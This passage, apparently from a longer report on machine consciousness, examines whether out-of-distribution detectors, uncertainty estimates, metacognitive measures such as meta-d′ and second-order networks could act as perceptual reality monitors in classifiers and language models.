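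The OOD monitor managed this by rejecting every picture, which is sensible when four out of five readings are wrong. Fog was a harder case. In the thickest fog, the network misread 29.3% of pictures. The monitor caught nearly all of these errors, but it also rejected another 66.6% of all pictures, which the network had read correctly. Dario and colleagues find this tolerable because such conditions are rare. A defender could add that the network had no record of success in fog, so nobody could have known in advance that those readings were safe.

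Another reply is to use both kinds of score. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if an OOD score and a confidence score each pass a separate threshold. They count a prediction as a failure if the input is from a new class or the label is wrong. Two scores did better than one on a standard set of benchmarks. The gain was large when the new images were very different from the training data and marginal when they were similar.

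Some of this gain comes from the measure itself. Li, Sha and colleagues report the best result over all pairs of thresholds, and setting one threshold low enough to accept everything reproduces the single-score system. Two scores can therefore never do worse than one by this measure. A deployed system has to fix its thresholds in advance, so it might gain less.

Finally, some poor results come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) examined a detector that seemed much worse than chance at recognising office memos as novel, with an AUROC of 0.326. The classifier had trained on memos, and the detector's sample of normal documents included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

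But correcting the tests did not close the gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 corrected tests, a simple classifier that had seen examples of both groups separated them with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector that had seen only familiar examples matched it. A brain may be better placed than these detectors because its monitor has to recognise a few recurring kinds of internally generated signal, such as imagery and memory, and a lifetime of imagining and remembering could supply examples.

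### Which task a reality monitor needs

The tracking requirement is that the verdict must vary with how reliable a state is as a guide to the world now. Of the two tasks, failure prediction is the relevant one. The unfamiliar pangolin, seen clearly, is like one of the 150 correct readings that the perfect novelty detector rejected, while the face-selective neurons that fire with no face present are like one of the 80 errors it missed. Novelty helps with tracking only where unfamiliar states are less reliable than familiar ones.

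Failure prediction still isn't quite the same as tracking, because a failure label records whether the classifier's answer was wrong, not whether the state behind it tracked the input. A classifier with no label for pangolins will be wrong about every pangolin, even if its features capture the animal's shape accurately. And if noise inside a network produced the features of a dog while the camera was pointed at a dog, the answer would count as a success even though the dog didn't cause those features.

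A detector that predicts failures well may also still not meet the object requirement. A teacher who knows that question seven is hard can predict which answers will be wrong without reading any of them. Similarly, a program could learn that classifiers often fail on dark, blurred pictures, and predict failures from the pictures alone. Its verdicts would be about how difficult the input is, even if they matched the classifier's errors very closely.

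An ordinary classifier computes its features from the image in a fixed way, so anything a monitor could work out from the features, another program could in principle work out from the image. A benchmark of images and labels therefore cannot show that a score is about the internal state, even if the score is computed from the features. To test this, researchers would have to change the state while keeping the image the same, for instance by adding noise to a hidden layer until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The change would not affect the output of a program that uses only the image.

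In aviation engineering, Dario and colleagues point out that when a monitor detects an anomaly in a network's features, nobody can be sure whether the input was unusual or the network misinterpreted it. They therefore reserve the term "OOD monitoring" for methods that use only the input and other sensor data.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that European aviation guidance lists the input, the output, and the "situation representation" (the network's internal picture of the scene) as things to monitor. It argues that established methods cover only the first two. For the third, it proposes a monitor that checks whether the representation contains the features that the network's output stage relies on, and discards the prediction if they are absent. This comes much closer to judging a first-order state, because an image can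 look normal and yield a confident answer while the relevant features are missing from the representation. But if a fault produced runway features with no runway in view, the prediction would pass the check.

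## Which kind of uncertainty a reality monitor must track

Researchers usually sort the reasons a classifier's answers can be unreliable into two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data there is, because the input leaves the answer open. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If she is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatoric. If she puts the chance at 20% but has too little data to trust that figure, her uncertainty about the figure is epistemic.

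### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability, and 1 bit when two labels have 0.5 each. Let θ stand for a network's parameters, meaning its weights. Training data leave many settings of θ plausible, and each setting gives its own prediction p(y | x, θ) for an input x. Averaging over the plausible settings gives

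$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, which is the uncertainty we would expect to remain if we knew the right parameters. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is how much we would expect knowing the parameters to reduce our uncertainty about the label. It is large when plausible networks make conflicting predictions.

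The table works this out for ensembles of two networks that choose between two labels.

| First network | Second network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.88 bits | 0.73 bits | 0.15 bits |

In the first row, both networks treat the input as ambiguous, while in the second they confidently predict different classes. The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both rows, so its softmax confidence doesn't distinguish the two cases.

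### Estimating the two parts

Nobody can average over every plausible setting of millions of weights, so engineers use a sample. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, describe several ways to get one:

- A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks.
- Monte Carlo dropout uses one network but runs it many times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its activations each time.
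- A Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and treats the plausible weights as a Gaussian around the trained ones. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change would quickly make the network fit the data worse. Engineers often do this for the last layer only.

Each method produces a set of predictions to put into the formula.

Epistemic uncertainty usually shrinks as training data accumulate, because the data rule out more parameter settings. Someone who tosses a fair coin 100 times can estimate its bias to within about 0.05, and 10,000 tosses narrow that to about 0.005. The next toss remains just as uncertain, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. More tosses also don't make it less likely that somebody will swap the coin for a die, which is why Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unusual inputs.

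That argument assumes that enough familiar data will settle what the model should predict everywhere. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where it doesn't. Suppose all the training examples come from one place, where the labels are random. At a second place, a single hidden coin flip has fixed every label. Examples from the first place carry no information about that flip, so the model's uncertainty about the second place stays at one bit however many of them it sees, and by the formula all of that uncertainty is epistemic. One labelled example from the second place would remove it.

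A perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would therefore keep flagging the second place, but real ensembles may not. Young tested a noisier version, in which the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (a bit is about 0.693 nats). Young trained eight small networks on many such problems, with a new hidden flip each time. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats by the end, because every network learned to make the same hedged predictions. The ensemble should have matched the second row of the table, but it came to resemble the first.

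Young's analysis of a simple linear model points to a different fault in ensembles whose networks train only once, on one dataset. Where the data don't determine a prediction, the ensemble's spread depends on the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance of these predictions, even though the data are the same.

### Separating the parts in practice

Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two estimates for twelve methods on ImageNet and found a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. If the two estimates measured different things, they should often differ. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues put the unavoidable part at no more than 0.45.

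Two unrelated scores did better than two halves of one formula. The Mahalanobis score had a correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary network. The Mahalanobis score detected corrupted images best and did not correlate with how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label, a stand-in for aleatoric uncertainty. However, it was tuned on corruptions of the same kind and strength, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one step stronger.

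De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that a correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates doesn't prove that the method failed to separate them. If images with high uncertainty of one kind tend to have high uncertainty of the other, good estimates will be correlated too. A fairer test changes one kind of uncertainty at a time. Adding training data should lower the epistemic estimate without changing the aleatoric one, and randomly swapping labels in the training set should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic one roughly the same.

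No method passed completely. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet gave a sound epistemic estimate, but its aleatoric estimate still responded to the wrong changes. With two labels, the formula also limits total uncertainty to 1 bit, so an input with the maximum aleatoric score must get an epistemic score of zero, even if it is a blurred photograph of an animal the network has never seen.

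Measures of epistemic uncertainty don't reliably do what people expect of them either. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites three studies in which aleatoric measures detected out-of-distribution inputs better than epistemic ones. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built datasets for which they could calculate the true uncertainty, then tested 17 methods. Most came closer to measuring the spread among plausible models than the likely error of the model in use. If a model is too simple for its task, it can be badly wrong even when that spread is small, and a monitor would need to catch the error.

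### Disputes about the distinction

Some researchers criticize the concepts of uncertainty as well as the estimates. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, consider a learner that has narrowed the probability of a label down to two possibilities, 0 or 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain. Other researchers equate epistemic uncertainty with distance from the training data, in which case it depends on how many similar examples the learner has seen.

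The entropy formula measures disagreement. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) calculates that the formula assigns 0.69 nats of epistemic uncertainty to this learner, but only 0.19 nats to a learner who has ruled out nothing and considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can also depend on what the predictor knows and which model is used. A coin toss is a standard example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Alamri and colleagues found that networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the task warranted. More data didn't reduce the excess, so it looked aleatoric, but adding units removed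 it.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues conclude in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that two categories are too few for everything researchers want to measure, and that the terms in the formula can be very poor estimates of what more data would achieve. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues defend the distinction by making it relative to a stated set-up, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric if only the amount of data may change, and epistemic if the model may change too. That seems reasonable, and it fits the coin and the small networks. It doesn't help much with reality monitoring, because every version of the distinction concerns what a model can predict from its input, and a reality monitor has to judge what caused the current activity.

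### Three test cases

Suppose ten networks classify photographs as cats or dogs. The table shows the ideal estimates for three cases, next to the verdict a reality monitor should give.

| Case | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Reality monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph of a cat | High | Low | From the world |
| Clear photograph of an unknown animal | Low | High | From the world |
| Clear photograph of a cat, with noise in the hidden units that produces dog features | Usually low | Depends on where the noise strikes | Not from the world |

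The blurred photograph makes it hard to tell which animal is present, and a monitor might reasonably report that uncertainty. But the blur came in through the camera. A person who sees a dim shape in fog can be unsure what it is without suspecting that they imagined it. The unknown animal is the same case as the pangolin above. Neither kind of uncertainty is a reason to call the percept unreal.

The third case is internal noise, which is variation in a system's own states that the input did not cause. If the noise affects one of the ten networks, nine will answer "cat" and one "dog". The averaged prediction is (0.9, 0.1), with an entropy of 0.47 bits, all of it epistemic. The score indicates that something is wrong, but it would be the same if one network had learned a bad rule.

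With a last-layer Laplace approximation, all the sampled predictions use the same features. If noise turns those into the features of a typical dog, every sample predicts "dog" and both uncertainty estimates stay close to zero. Weaker noise might leave the features halfway between cat and dog. Every sample would then split its probability between the two, and the fault would look like a blurred photograph.

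We can give internal noise its own term. If ε stands for the noise on a particular run, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$H(y\mid x) = H(y\mid x,\theta,\varepsilon) + I(y;\theta\mid x) + I(y;\varepsilon\mid x,\theta)$$

Engineers could estimate the last term, internal noise, by running the same network many times on the same image and measuring how much the answers vary. Monte Carlo dropout already does this, since it randomly switches off units, which changes the hidden states while the image and the weights stay the same. Its users count the resulting spread as epistemic uncertainty because they treat each pattern of switched-off units as a different plausible network. If a fault switched off the same units, the spread would be internal noise.

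A reality monitor has to identify the individual run that went wrong, and even this third term can't do that. Suppose noise turns a cat into a dog on one run in a hundred, and the network is certain of its answer every time. The term is then 0.08 bits. It describes the network's behaviour on this photograph over many runs, so it is the same for the 99 good runs as for the bad one. Comparing each run with the others would identify the bad run here, because the others produce "cat". But the comparison would miss the error if an expectation made the network answer "dog" on every run.

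### Noise in deployed classifiers

The third case doesn't arise in most deployed classifiers, because they run deterministically. Engineers generally use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards. Deep ensembles also use randomness only in training, so each trained network always gives the same answer for the same image. Parallel hardware can still add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the last digits, and a memory fault can occasionally flip a bit. Unlike spontaneous firing in the brain, neither regularly causes false percepts.

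An ordinary classifier therefore fails the sources requirement, which is that first-order states can arise in more than one way. This also makes the tracking requirement impossible to test, because a monitor attached to such a classifier could label every state "caused by the input" and always be right without checking anything.

The answer changes if the camera counts as part of the system. Michel's imaginary robot had to catch bursts of noise in its own colour sensors. A real camera also produces such noise, which would then be internal to the system even though the network behind the camera is deterministic. On this view, Dario and colleagues' monitor would deserve some credit for rejecting every runway picture corrupted with heavy noise. But a novelty detector can find heavy static easily because it looks nothing like a normal picture. A disturbance that looks like a familiar object would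 be harder to detect.

Engineers could also leave dropout on after training. That might satisfy HOT-1, the indicator from Butlin and colleagues that accepts noisy perception modules. It would give a monitor random disturbances to detect, but no memories or expectations. Those would require a network that can produce its own perceptual states, for instance through connections from later layers back to earlier ones.

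## Measuring how well a score tracks its system's own errors

A monitor meets the tracking requirement only if its verdicts vary with the reliability of the states it judges. Psychologists measure a closely related ability in people with two tasks on every trial. The participant makes a judgment about the world, such as whether a pattern tilts left or right (the type-1 task), and rates how likely that judgment is to be correct (the type-2 task). Failure prediction is a type-2 task for a machine, with the classifier's label as the judgment and the detector's score as the confidence rating.

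### The type-2 curve

Suppose a participant gets 100 answers right and 50 wrong, and reports high confidence in 70 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The type-2 hit rate is 70/100 = 0.70 and the type-2 false-alarm rate is 20/50 = 0.40. These two rates give one point on the type-2 ROC curve. Joining the point to the corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.70 - 0.40) = 0.65$$

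A finer confidence scale adds points to the curve. If the participant could also answer "certain", and gave that answer for 40 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, the area would rise to about 0.70. A coarse scale can therefore make confidence look less informative than it is.

This area, the type-2 AUROC, measures type-2 sensitivity, which is separate from calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person has perfect sensitivity but terrible calibration. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the opposite case, a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. Although the model is perfectly calibrated, its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

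### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

The type-2 AUROC is usually higher when the task is easier. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such tasks, explains why. Each pattern produces some amount of internal evidence, x. Over many trials, x follows one bell curve for left-tilted patterns and another, further to the right, for right-tilted ones. The participant answers "right" whenever x exceeds a criterion. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is the type-1 sensitivity:

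$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of right-tilted patterns that the participant calls "right", F is the share of left-tilted patterns that they call "right", and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. If H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

An ideal observer would base confidence on the distance between x and the criterion, because evidence close to the criterion could easily have come from either kind of pattern. With the criterion halfway between the curves, this observer's type-2 AUROC is 0.80 when d′ is 2 and 0.66 when d′ is 1. The observer uses the evidence perfectly in both cases, so its score is lower when d′ is 1 only because the task is harder.

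Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau, the author of perceptual reality monitoring theory, introduced a correction in 2012. Their measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the participant's confidence ratings. Suppose a participant has a d′ of 2.0 but a type-2 AUROC of only 0.72. An ideal observer would get that area with a d′ of 1.4, so meta-d′ is 1.4. (In practice, researchers fit the whole pattern of ratings and not just the area.) The ratio meta-d′/d′, or metacognitive efficiency, is then

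$$\frac{1.4}{2.0} = 0.7$$

A ratio of 1 means the participant made full use of the evidence behind their answers when rating their confidence. A ratio of 0.7 means some of that evidence was unavailable for the ratings, or the participant used it badly.

### A perfect ratio without a monitor

A two-line program could score perfectly. One line answers "right" if x is above zero, and the other reports the size of x as its confidence. In the standard model, the program's meta-d′ equals its d′. But it uses the same number for both the answer and the confidence, and has no second state that represents the first.

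Softmax confidence works in much the same way. In an image classifier with two labels, the sign of the difference between the logits determines the label, and the size of the difference determines the confidence. If the difference follows two equally wide bell curves, one for each kind of image, softmax confidence has a ratio of exactly 1. Any other ratio would mainly show that the curves had some other shape.

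The ratio is more informative for a score that engineers compute separately from the logits, such as the Mahalanobis score. A low ratio would show that the score misses much of the evidence behind the label, and a ratio above 1 would show that the score uses evidence not reflected in the label. But neither the ratio nor a failure-prediction benchmark can establish that the score is about an internal state.

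### Weaknesses of the measure

The calculation of meta-d′ assumes that a task has two possible answers and that the evidence for each kind of stimulus follows a bell curve of the same width. But many image classifiers choose among hundreds of labels, and real evidence often varies more for one kind of stimulus than for another.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data from two-choice experiments. In one test, he corrupted a few confidence ratings by lowering them for correct answers and raising them for errors. A valid measure should fall as a result, and all 17 did. Corrupting 2% of ratings lowered average meta-d′ in one dataset from 1.14 to 0.98.

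But many of the measures depended strongly on task performance, and most gave inconsistent results when the same people were retested. Rahnev cites conflicting evidence on whether dividing by d′ fully corrects for difficulty, with one study finding no strong dependence on performance and another finding a significant correlation. Michel points out in *Confidence in consciousness research* that the ratio also tends to fall when people become more reluctant to report high confidence. This is a serious problem for experiments that hide a stimulus, because hiding it probably lowers confidence too. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect, though according to Servajean and Servajean he still considers the ratio a good default.

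### Language models

Servajean and Servajean applied the measure to three language models released in 2025. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They gave each answer with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

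| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′/d′ | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
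| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's ratio hardly changed between tasks, although its type-2 AUROC varied from 0.73 to 0.87. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders, as when DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second but a lower ratio. The same problem affects comparisons of failure predictors on different classifiers, because a more accurate classifier can make the same kind of score look better.

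A second experiment warned the models that one of the two answers would be risky if wrong. GPT-5 became much more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other models usually did too. This is a step towards the use requirement, since the models took risk into account when they chose an answer. But it doesn't show that their confidence guided the choice, because a model could move its criterion when the prompt mentions a risk, without assessing any particular answer. Servajean and Servajean don't claim that the models genuinely monitor themselves.

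Cacioli studied open-ended trivia questions, for which meta-d′ is not well defined because the model does not choose between two answers. Researchers sometimes get round this by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of stimulus. But then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the ratio is close to 1 whatever the quality of the confidence. Cacioli instead measured how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right:

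$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

H is the entropy of correctness, and I is the mutual information between confidence and correctness. For the participant with 100 right answers and 50 wrong ones, H is 0.918 bits. Knowing whether confidence was high or low reduces that uncertainty by 0.060 bits, which is I, so the measure I/H is about 0.07.

The study covered four small open models and 224,000 answers. It measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the answer, which Cacioli describes as a measure of fluency and not a pure metacognitive signal. Scores on the main set of questions ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3. If each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, Llama's accuracy would rise from 47.8% to 74.0% and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%.

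An earlier version of the study reported that the less accurate models' confidence was more informative. Cacioli withdrew this claim after finding that the automatic marking had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mostly because the model put them inside longer sentences. Any measure of this kind depends on someone other than the model knowing which answers are right.

How researchers ask for confidence also matters. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six main models for whole-number ratings on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale of 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. The reported ratios ran from 0.62 to 0.92 on this scale and from 0.68 to 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 20, where every model did better.

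These ratios are hard to interpret because Dai and Wang calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from how confidence differed between right and wrong answers, the method Cacioli criticises. The type-2 AUROCs, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on the 0-to-100 scale, avoid this objection but do not correct for difficulty.

### Training a model to report what it knows

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried to improve these reports through training. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, then moved the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. A copy earned two points if it answered correctly and said "yes", one point if it said "no", whether or not its answer was correct, and nothing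 if it answered incorrectly and said "yes".

Their main measure applies the formula for d′ directly to the type-2 rates. For the participant with rates of 0.70 and 0.40, it gives z(0.70) − z(0.40) ≈ 0.78. Training raised this score in all five models they tested. The three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score rose from 0.29 to 1.02, but its accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%, so some of the gain may have come from the task becoming easier for the model. The smallest Qwen2.5 model is better evidence because its score rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one percentage point.

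The training also improved reports about facts the model had just learned. Park and colleagues taught the smallest model about invented events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its score on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had not been trained to report whether it knew them.

The measure assumes that confidence follows bell curves for correct and incorrect answers. Michel says simulations and experiments have shown this to be wrong, so a general tendency to say "yes" can affect the score. Park and colleagues partly address this with type-2 AUROCs for the three Qwen models, which all reached about 0.75 after training.

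The separate conversations prevent the model from judging its knowledge by rereading its answer, but they create a different problem for anyone looking for a reality monitor. A reality monitor has to judge a state that is present now, and the "yes" or "no" cannot refer to the particular state that produced the answer. At best, it is a prediction about what the model can usually recall.

### Dissociations between answers and confidence

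A monitor that is separate from the process it judges should sometimes change or fail independently of it. For example, confidence can lose information that the answer uses. Michel describes an experiment by Vlassova and colleagues (2014) in which participants judged the direction of visible moving dots after being shown other moving dots that were hidden from awareness. When the hidden dots moved in the same direction as the visible ones, answers improved, but confidence and meta-d′ stayed the same.

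This shows that answers and confidence do not always use the same information, but it doesn't identify what produces the confidence. A program that rounded x to the nearest whole number before reporting it would also lose information. A ratio above 1 doesn't prove there is a monitor either, because evidence may continue to arrive after the person has answered, or the person may notice how easily they pressed the key.

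An intervention that changes confidence without changing task performance would be stronger evidence, especially if another intervention had the reverse effect. Rounis and colleagues (2010) found that magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex lowered metacognitive efficiency. The main change was an increase in low-confidence correct answers, not high-confidence errors. In a reality monitor, the first pattern would suggest that it was rejecting real signals, and the second that it was accepting noise.

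Even a clean dissociation would show only that confidence has its own mechanism. To show that the mechanism monitors reality, researchers would need to compare equally strong states with different causes, such as one produced by a real face and one produced by internal noise. The standard model would assign both the same confidence, whereas a reality monitor could use other cues to tell them apart.

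The ratio meta-d′/d′ might not reveal a monitor's ability to detect noise. If the monitor detected the noise before the person answered, the person would stop reporting a face that wasn't there. Both d′ and meta-d′ would rise, and the ratio could stay the same. The most useful experiment would therefore control the cause of the person's perceptual state directly, as researchers do when they alter a language model's activations and ask whether it detected the change.

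### Confidence as evidence of conscious perception

Michel argues that a drop in metacognitive efficiency can be evidence of unconscious perception. The argument is about patterns over many trials, not single ratings. If experimenters paid someone $100 for every "guess" response, the person would say "guess" every time but would still see the stimuli.

The central assumption is that unconscious sensory activity makes metacognition less efficient. If nothing else did, a ratio of 0.7 would mean that conscious perception accounted for 70% of the person's sensitivity. But memory failures, random noise in the ratings and hallucinations also reduce efficiency, so researchers have to compare conditions that differ in conscious perception but are otherwise as similar as possible.

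The best-known comparison involves GY, a man with blindsight, a condition in which damage to the visual cortex leaves people able to respond to things they say they cannot see. Persaud and colleagues (2011) adjusted the stimuli so that GY was equally accurate in his normal and blind fields. After each answer, he could bet on being right or take a coin flip for the same stakes. Morales and Lau, in *Confidence Tracks Consciousness*, report that his bets still tracked his accuracy in the blind field, but much less well than in the normal field. Because accuracy was equal, the difference can't be due to the task being easier in one field.

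Morales and Lau suggest why conscious perception might help people judge how confident to be. Someone who consciously sees a "5" may also grasp that it looks more like a "3" than a "1". They would then have reason to be less confident when the alternatives are 5 and 3 than when they are 5 and 1. The explanation is speculative. It adapts the higher-order theory of the philosopher David Rosenthal, who rejects confidence as a measure of consciousness.

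People can also be confident in an answer without being aware of the stimulus. Morales and Lau imagine a participant who knows that 70% of the stimuli are type A. With eyes closed, this person could answer "A" every time and be fairly confident. Some people with blindsight report a feeling that something moved, but deny that the feeling is visual. Charles and colleagues (2013) found that people could tell their correct answers from their errors even for digits they said they had not seen.

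Michel replies that Charles and colleagues' participants had extra time to change their minds before rating their confidence, and that some may have said "unseen" when they were merely unsure. If so, the effect should shrink when people answer and rate their confidence at the same time, which seems a fair test. Ratings of confidence and visibility also usually follow similar patterns, which gives broader support for using confidence.

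Morales and Lau do not claim that consciousness is necessary or sufficient for good metacognition. Even if unconscious perception always lowers metacognitive efficiency in people, an efficient machine need not perceive consciously, because softmax confidence can have an efficiency ratio of 1 for purely mathematical reasons. GY's betting is informative because researchers can compare his blind field with his normal one, and nobody has an equivalent comparison for GPT-5.

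## Second networks trained to read a first network's hidden states

Softmax confidence comes from the same numbers as the answer it is supposed to check. A second-order network is a separate network that takes a first network's hidden activations as input and evaluates them. This arrangement looks much more like the two layers of a higher-order theory than softmax confidence does. Psychologists were building such networks as models of awareness by 2007, and engineers later built similar ones to catch classifiers' mistakes.

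### Networks that bet on another network's answers

A network can learn a lot about its task without having access to what it has learned. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, describe this as knowledge that is in the network but not for the network. To provide that access, they trained a second network on the first one's hidden units.

The first network identified digits. It had seven inputs (one for each bar of a digit on a digital watch), 100 hidden units and ten outputs. Its hidden units fed the second network, which had 100 hidden units and two outputs, a high wager and a low one. The second network was trained to wager high when the first identified the digit correctly and low when it didn't. The idea comes from experiments in which people bet on their own answers. If they answer well but bet poorly, this suggests that they aren't aware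 of what they know.

Over 200 passes through the digits, the second network's wagering got worse, fell to chance at about the 40th pass, and then improved. Early on, the first network was usually wrong and the second nearly always bet low. By the 40th pass the first network was right half the time, so always betting low would have been correct only half the time. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that the second network then began to learn to use the hidden units to tell the first network's right answers from its wrong ones.

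That may be so, but a network that ignored the hidden units could produce much the same curve. If the first network is right with probability p, and the second always places whichever bet is more often correct, the second network's share of correct bets is the larger of p and 1 − p. As p rises from 0.1, this share falls from 0.9 to 0.5, then climbs back towards 1. The type-2 AUROC would be 0.5 throughout. With only ten digits to learn, a second network could also do well by betting low on every 8, for example.

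### Simulated blindsight

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, simulated three experiments in which people placed wagers. One involved GY, a man with blindsight whose bets tracked his accuracy less well in his blind field than in his sighted field. The first network learned to reproduce its input pattern at its output. A layer of comparator units then subtracted each output from the matching input, and the second network learned to wager from the differences. To imitate blindsight, the researchers added noise to the patterns after training.

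A wager is good if it is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. The first two columns below come from Pasquali and colleagues' results. We can calculate the type-2 AUROC from them using the formula for a single point on the curve.

| | Right answers | Good wagers | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GY, stimuli below threshold | 74% | 32% | 0.47 |
| GY, stimuli above threshold | 90% | 80% | 0.80 |
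| Networks, noisy patterns | 78.5% | 48.5% | 0.64 |
| Networks, original patterns | 80% | 66% | 0.70 |

Pasquali and colleagues treat 48.5% as chance. But the networks bet high on only 31% of the noisy trials, while nearly four in five answers were right, so wagers unrelated to accuracy would have been good only about 39% of the time. By the type-2 AUROC, the networks kept most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and mainly became more cautious, whereas GY's wagers below threshold carried no useful information. The simulation therefore fits his behaviour less well than the percentages suggest.

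In the second simulation, the researchers trained the second network on random patterns and froze it, then reset the first network and taught it to recognise letter strings that follow an artificial grammar. After long training, the first network was right 98% of the time and 65% of the second network's wagers were good, compared with 72% and 56% after short training. The second network had never trained on the grammar, so its skill at wagering had carried over to a new task.

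In both of these simulations, the second network reads the differences between the first network's input and output, not its hidden units. These differences are close to the reconstruction error that some anomaly detectors use. They are useful for reality monitoring because if noise in the hidden layer produced the output for a face when the input contained none, the second network would detect the mismatch. It would be much less effective against noise in the input, which the first network might reproduce. The human monitor can't rely on such a direct comparison if Michel is right that retinal ganglion cells send it nothing directly.

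Only the third of Pasquali and colleagues' simulations, of a gambling task with four decks of cards, connects the second network to the first network's hidden units. In this simulation, the second network learns to predict whether the chosen card will win. The researchers consider this a poorer model of awareness because what the second network learns depends on the first network's task and doesn't represent how accurate the first network's knowledge is.

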